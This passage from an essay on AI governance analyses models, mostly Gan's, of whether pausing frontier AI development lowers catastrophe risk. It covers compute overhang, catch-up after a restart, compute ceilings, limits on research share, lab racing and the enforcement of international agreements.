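Gan also considers the opposite extreme, in which safety research produces no knowledge. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start of the period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, as long as compute keeps growing.

This happens because the early models in the scenario are far less dangerous than the late ones. The first model's state hazard is 0.00235 a month, and the last model's is about 250 times as high. A year with the first model adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Because compute has kept growing, the laboratory then restarts at twice its old speed and passes through the dangerous models faster than it would have without the pause. This cuts the state hazard that lay ahead by 0.201, or 29 per cent, so the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173 overall.

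The saving comes entirely from making up lost time. If compute had stopped growing, the laboratory would have restarted at its old speed, and the pause would have added the 0.028 and saved nothing.

The pause's start date also matters, because the hazard of waiting rises with the capability of the model in use, while the hazard saved by faster progress stays about the same. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the laboratory holds a fairly dangerous model for a year, which adds more hazard than the faster progress saves. A pause starting at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

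| 12-month pause in Gan's scenario | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Nothing learned, compute growing, from month 15 | 83% |
| Nothing learned, compute frozen, from the start | 76% |
| Nothing learned, compute growing, from the start | 70% |
| All compute serves customers, from month 10 | 63% |
| Usual safety research, compute frozen, from the start | 40% (assumed) |
| Research compute moved to safety, faster progress afterwards, from month 1.5 | 20% |
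| Research compute moved to safety, old pace afterwards, from the start | 15% |

In the fifth row, safety teams still learn at half their usual speed by studying the models that customers use.

If nobody learns anything in the extra time, a steady slowdown does worse than an early pause. A government limit on capability research of 7.7 per cent of compute throughout would delay the final milestone by a year and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the laboratory would spend longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones. Amodei's proposal to pace development instead of halting it therefore depends on people learning something useful in that time. He argues that they would, because today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago.

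The 4.7-point effect is small, and the model is uncertain. To keep the full-speed risk at 75 per cent when safety research has no effect, Gan has to assume that AI models are less dangerous. Without that adjustment, the full-speed risk is 99.6 per cent and the pause lowers it by less than half a point. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points.

Other forecasters put the risk far below 75 per cent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a 25 per cent forecast for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The paper uses 25 per cent as a lower case. With all the hazards scaled down to match, the pause in which nothing is learned would lower the 25 per cent risk by about 2.7 percentage points.

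### If speed itself is dangerous

In Gan's model, a laboratory that doubles its speed has twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total doesn't change. For the choice that AI Impacts describes, this assumption oddly implies that two idle years followed by a jump would be safer than two years of steady progress. The total step hazard would be the same, nobody would spend time with the intermediate models, and safety researchers would have two full years before the first dangerous step.

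Step hazard probably rises more than proportionally with speed, because developers who rush through several model generations have less time to notice that something has gone wrong with one before they train the next. If so, making the same progress in less time is more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine the same trade-off for technology in general. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, stopping growth is not safe, because the danger from that technology continues. Growth can bring solutions sooner, and it makes societies richer and more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate with the lowest total risk is therefore usually above zero and may be high. The 2024 version of the paper gives the mechanism behind Gan's result, which is that acceleration "decreases the time spent at each technology level".

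They also explain when this reasoning weakens, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026). Doing risky experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged, but if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard, faster growth raises the total. The safest growth rate is then limited, although it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. Gan cites the paper on this point and accepts that faster catch-up could add risk in that case.

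Gan doesn't calculate how strong this effect would have to be to cancel the pause's benefit, but the scenario's numbers allow a rough estimate. If the monthly step hazard rose with the square of speed, the pause in which nothing is learned would add about 0.29 to the step hazard after the restart. That outweighs the 0.20 reduction in state hazard, so the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by nearly three percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The benefit disappears when the hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. Nobody has measured this exponent, and both 1.6 and 2 seem plausible.

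When step hazard is convex in speed, the safest way to make a given amount of progress in a given time, counting only step hazard, is at a constant speed. A halt followed by a burst therefore adds step hazard. If developers made two years of progress in six months, the total step hazard would be four times as high under the square rule, while the state hazard would be a quarter of what it would have been. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the risk comes from having AI and how much from building it. Gan assumes an even split at full speed.

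The effect would be stronger in the scenarios that worry critics of AI 2040, where developers restart with 100 times the compute, whereas Gan's laboratory restarts at twice its old speed. The faster the restart, the more the result depends on how step hazard behaves at speeds nobody has experienced.

### Time with the most capable models

AI Impacts thinks that time is worth more to safety researchers "near the end", shortly before AI becomes very dangerous. By then researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like, and politicians may be more willing to act. If this view is right, a halt followed by a burst of faster progress would be a bad trade, because it gives people more time early and less time late.

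In Gan's main scenario, if every later milestone simply moves back, a one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit of a month's pause shrinks over time, and from month 15.9 another month of waiting does more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and there is little future hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

Gan tests whether better research on stronger models would change the best time for a 12-month pause. If such research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time is still the start. If half of safety knowledge is lost as models improve, the best time moves to month 2.1, with almost no gain. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 points, only about three more than the 44.8 from pausing at the start.

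Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead concludes that in many of his scenarios the best policy is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then wait a few months or a few years before deploying it. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until developers have AGI, because until then researchers can't study the system that will matter most. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects a "safety windfall" of very fast progress for weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, and diminishing returns after that.

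The authors disagree partly because they mean different things by a pause. In Gan's model, the current system stays in use during the pause, so a late pause leaves the world exposed to a dangerous model for a year. In Bostrom's account, developers have built the system but not yet released it at scale. A late halt that also restricted use of the newest models would have much less state hazard than Gan's late pause, although a system can also be dangerous in the laboratory during testing.

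Under Bostrom's assumptions, a burst of progress is harmful because it shortens the period when safety research is most productive. The harm is large only if developers release the final system as soon as they have it. If they can hold it back, they still get that productive period, however fast they reached the system. An early pause then doesn't rule out a late one, provided that the burst after the early pause doesn't leave rivals so close together that none of them dares to wait.

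Bostrom also counts the harm done by delay, which Gan's risk figures leave out. He considers people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that superintelligence could cure most diseases and ageing. On these assumptions, people have about 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, so launching immediately would raise the average even if the chance of killing everyone were 96 per cent. A long delay would then do great harm, but an erased pause would do almost none, whatever safety it gained, because the medicines would arrive when they would have anyway.

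The 1,400-year figure depends on Bostrom's assumption that ageing can be stopped, and he leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer wait. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

Bostrom leaves overhang out of his calculations but lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. He also lists pausing too early, which could lead people to conclude that the pause was pointless and make them less willing to pause again. If developers visibly made up the lost time within a few years, people would be more likely to draw that conclusion, even if the safety research done during the pause turned out to be valuable.

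## Can a pause be ended slowly enough for the delay to last?

AI Impacts points out that a pause leads to a sudden jump only if developers can catch up and the rule ends or fails suddenly. Governments can do little to prevent catch-up at the restart, because by then the chips have arrived and researchers have published their methods. They have more control over how the rule ends, since they can set the terms on which training resumes.

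### Ceilings on training compute

The simplest rule is a ceiling on training-run size that expires on a set date. If chips and methods have kept improving on schedule, developers can then start the run they would have started without the pause, and most of the delay soon disappears. AI Impacts prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or a lasting system of audits that includes safety tests, neither of which lifts every restriction on a single date.

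The delay that a rising ceiling on training compute preserves depends on the level the ceiling starts from. Suppose that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold a year, and that a government holds the ceiling still for a year and then raises it fivefold a year. The largest training run stays a year behind where it would have been without the pause, but effective compute is only about seven months behind because methods kept improving. To keep effective compute a full year behind, the government would have to lower the ceiling as methods improved during the pause, to about 29 per cent of its original level, and then raise it fivefold a year from there. If it instead kept the ceiling at its original level during the pause and then raised it 16-fold a year, training compute would catch up with its no-pause level about 17 months after the pause ended.

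*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that advocates using compute thresholds to trigger a pause, acknowledges that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated and suggests using capability tests to adjust it over time. But a lower threshold is harder to enforce, because more developers can afford runs of that size. AI Impacts notes that monitoring every run above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20, and that any given threshold gets harder to monitor as the world's compute grows.

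How much progress speeds up after a pause depends partly on how far the government raises the compute ceiling at each step. If it raised the ceiling about 2.2-fold every six months while methods kept improving, each new model would have about four times the effective compute of the one before, the same increase as without a pause. Progress after the restart would then be no faster than usual, and developers would not make up the lost time.

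A limit on chips would keep slowing developers after it ended because, as Davidson argues, they would first have to build new data centres and factories. Nobody would need to police their research at that point, but inspectors would have to prevent stockpiling, since stored chips would let progress jump when the limit ended.

### Restarting with an eighth of the compute

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out a restart that preserves the whole delay without limiting chips. The rule limits the share of a laboratory's compute that goes to capability research. In Gan's scenario that share is normally one half, and compute quadruples every year. After a 12-month halt the laboratory has four times as much compute, so an eighth of it equals what half of it was on the day research stopped:

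1/8 × 4 = 1/2 × 1

Compute then keeps growing at its old rate, so an eighth of it always equals what the laboratory would have used a year earlier without the pause. In the model, the speed of research depends only on the compute used and on how capable the laboratory's own AI systems are. Both match what they would have been a year earlier without the pause, so the laboratory repeats the same path exactly, 12 months late.

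More generally, the new share is the old share divided by compute's growth factor during the halt. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the share would be one-fifth after a one-year halt. In Gan's scenario, it would be one thirty-second after two years. The table applies Gan's model to three shares after a 12-month halt.

| Share of compute for capability research | Delay of a milestone due at month 18 | Delay of milestones far in the future |
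|---|---|---|
| One half, as before | 5.2 months | Almost none |
| One quarter | 8.4 months | 6 months |
| One eighth | 12 months | 12 months |

The delay lasts only as long as the limit does. If the government let the laboratory return to one half after a year at one eighth, the milestone due at month 18 would still come about nine months late, but one due at month 60 only about a month late. In Gan's scenario, the limit would have to last 18 months after the restart, until AI outperformed top experts at nearly everything. In a slower scenario, it might have to last many years.

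A delay of exactly 12 months also requires that nobody improve methods during the halt. A laboratory that could apply a year of other people's published work would start further along the path.

Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule. In practice, a regulator would need to know how much compute the laboratory had and how it used each part, and would again struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A laboratory that passed off another eighth of its compute as safety work would double its research compute and cut the delay of the milestone due at month 18 from 12 months to 8.4.

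A laboratory could also get around a limit on the share of its compute used for research by buying more chips, since an eighth of a stock four times as large equals half of the original. A limit on the amount of research compute would prevent this. Barnett describes one form, a cap on the number of operations a developer may use in a given period. He notes that doubling such a cap would have a relatively small effect on how many of his 36 innovations researchers could still have found, so regulators could raise it in steps without a sudden jump in research.

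Customers would bear some of the cost. In the cheapest plan Gan finds that meets the scenario's safety target, the laboratory spends 7.5 months using all its compute for safety research. It then splits its compute between capability research (21 per cent), safety research (40 per cent) and customers (39 per cent). Over five years customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of the laboratory's services, but over the first two years they lose about half, mostly because each better model reaches them 7.5 months late. A company would probably lobby against such a rule or look for ways around it.

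### Why a laboratory would exceed its share

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three laboratories competing for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's final value. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. If all three restart after a one-year pause with an eighth of their compute devoted to research, and one secretly returns to half, it finishes nearly seven months before the others, which raises its chance of winning from 33 to about 45 per cent.

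The three laboratories compete for the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, although a catastrophe would destroy them all. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while the three together would accept it for 0.0025, so a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last. Competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference between the two thresholds, partly because Gan set its strength so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research.

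If one laboratory kept to the slow pace alone, its rivals would slow down only partly. The White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 commits them to safety controls and audits, but it doesn't solve this problem because it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

Gan finds that laboratories would slow down on their own if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, publications would be late and incomplete, and foreign rivals would read them too.

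A slow restart could still keep the leader ahead of a foreign rival that rejected the rule altogether. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's ideas. The follower slows down as it catches up because it has less left to copy. If the leader restarts while still ahead, it can stay ahead by using about 0.9 per cent of its compute for capability research, and an eighth is far more than that. The leader would need a larger share against a rival that did more of its own research.

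### How long an agreement can hold

If two countries pause together, the compute that accumulates during the pause makes their agreement harder to keep, because the later the follower cheats, the less time it needs to catch up. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 after two. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart within that time.

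Gan combines this with a game in which each government decides, at regular reviews, whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. The payoffs are the same for both countries:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Advancing while the rival pauses and doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan's figures come from assumed values of 1 for survival and 4 for control over the outcome, with the two countries sharing control equally if they race. Gan also assumes that the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do, and that racing costs more than pausing. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

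Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race. With inspections, a country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent.

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. At Gan's assumed cost, 1.5 pays for enough monitoring to detect an ongoing violation after 18 months on average. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of detecting it. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which adequate inspections would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

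| Assumption changed | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

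Gan estimates that equal safety research cuts the risk during a joint three-year pause by about a third. That raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for inspections. Cheaper monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 without any change in safety research. The example stops at month 31.8 because the pause ends at month 36, and a country that cheated after that point could not catch up before the leader restarted.

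These dates are very sensitive to the payoffs. When Gan uses the catastrophe probabilities from the 18-month scenario instead, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know that. The dates also assume that overtaking the halted leader is decisive in itself. Yet in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after its scheduled restart.

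If both sides know the end date, neither gains by cheating in the last few months, but ending the pause all at once on that date allows the fast restart that a slow one is meant to prevent. With a slow restart, inspections would have to continue as long as research compute was limited, because a country could gain an advantage throughout that time by moving its spare compute into research. After a two-year halt, a laboratory in Gan's scenario that went from using one thirty-second of its compute for research to using half would immediately do research four times as fast. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest after the longest pauses.

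Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart or a detection deadline that shortens over time. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year into it.

### Would governments dare to end a pause?

One participant in the 2023 debate on pausing AI had the opposite worry, that a temporary pause might never end. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump when it ends, and governments that see the jump coming may keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly. The participant estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

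The essay gives precedents for both a short pause and a lasting one. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a plan to close every reactor. The author expects AI to follow the German example, because governments may demand proof that a new system is safe and nobody knows how to provide it.

The German case may be a poor guide, because a country that gives up nuclear power doesn't fear that a neighbour's reactors will make the neighbour dominant. In Gan's model, such fear makes a long pause more likely to break down than to become permanent. Governments also have less reason to hesitate over ending a short pause, because the jump when it ends is smaller.

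A slow restart would remove much of the jump that might make governments hesitate. The author lists a very slow end to the pause among the bad outcomes, because a delay of decades would deprive people of cures and prosperity. Someone who wants a delay of one or two years could still favour a slow restart that ends when AI has passed the most dangerous milestones.

Critics replied in the comments that a pause could provide most of its benefit without being permanent, and that governments could allow particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe. The author had also argued that an indefinite pause would eventually require something like a global police state, because training gets cheaper every year. One critic answered that governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before that happened. If so, an indefinite pause would probably end abruptly, after compute had accumulated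 for years.
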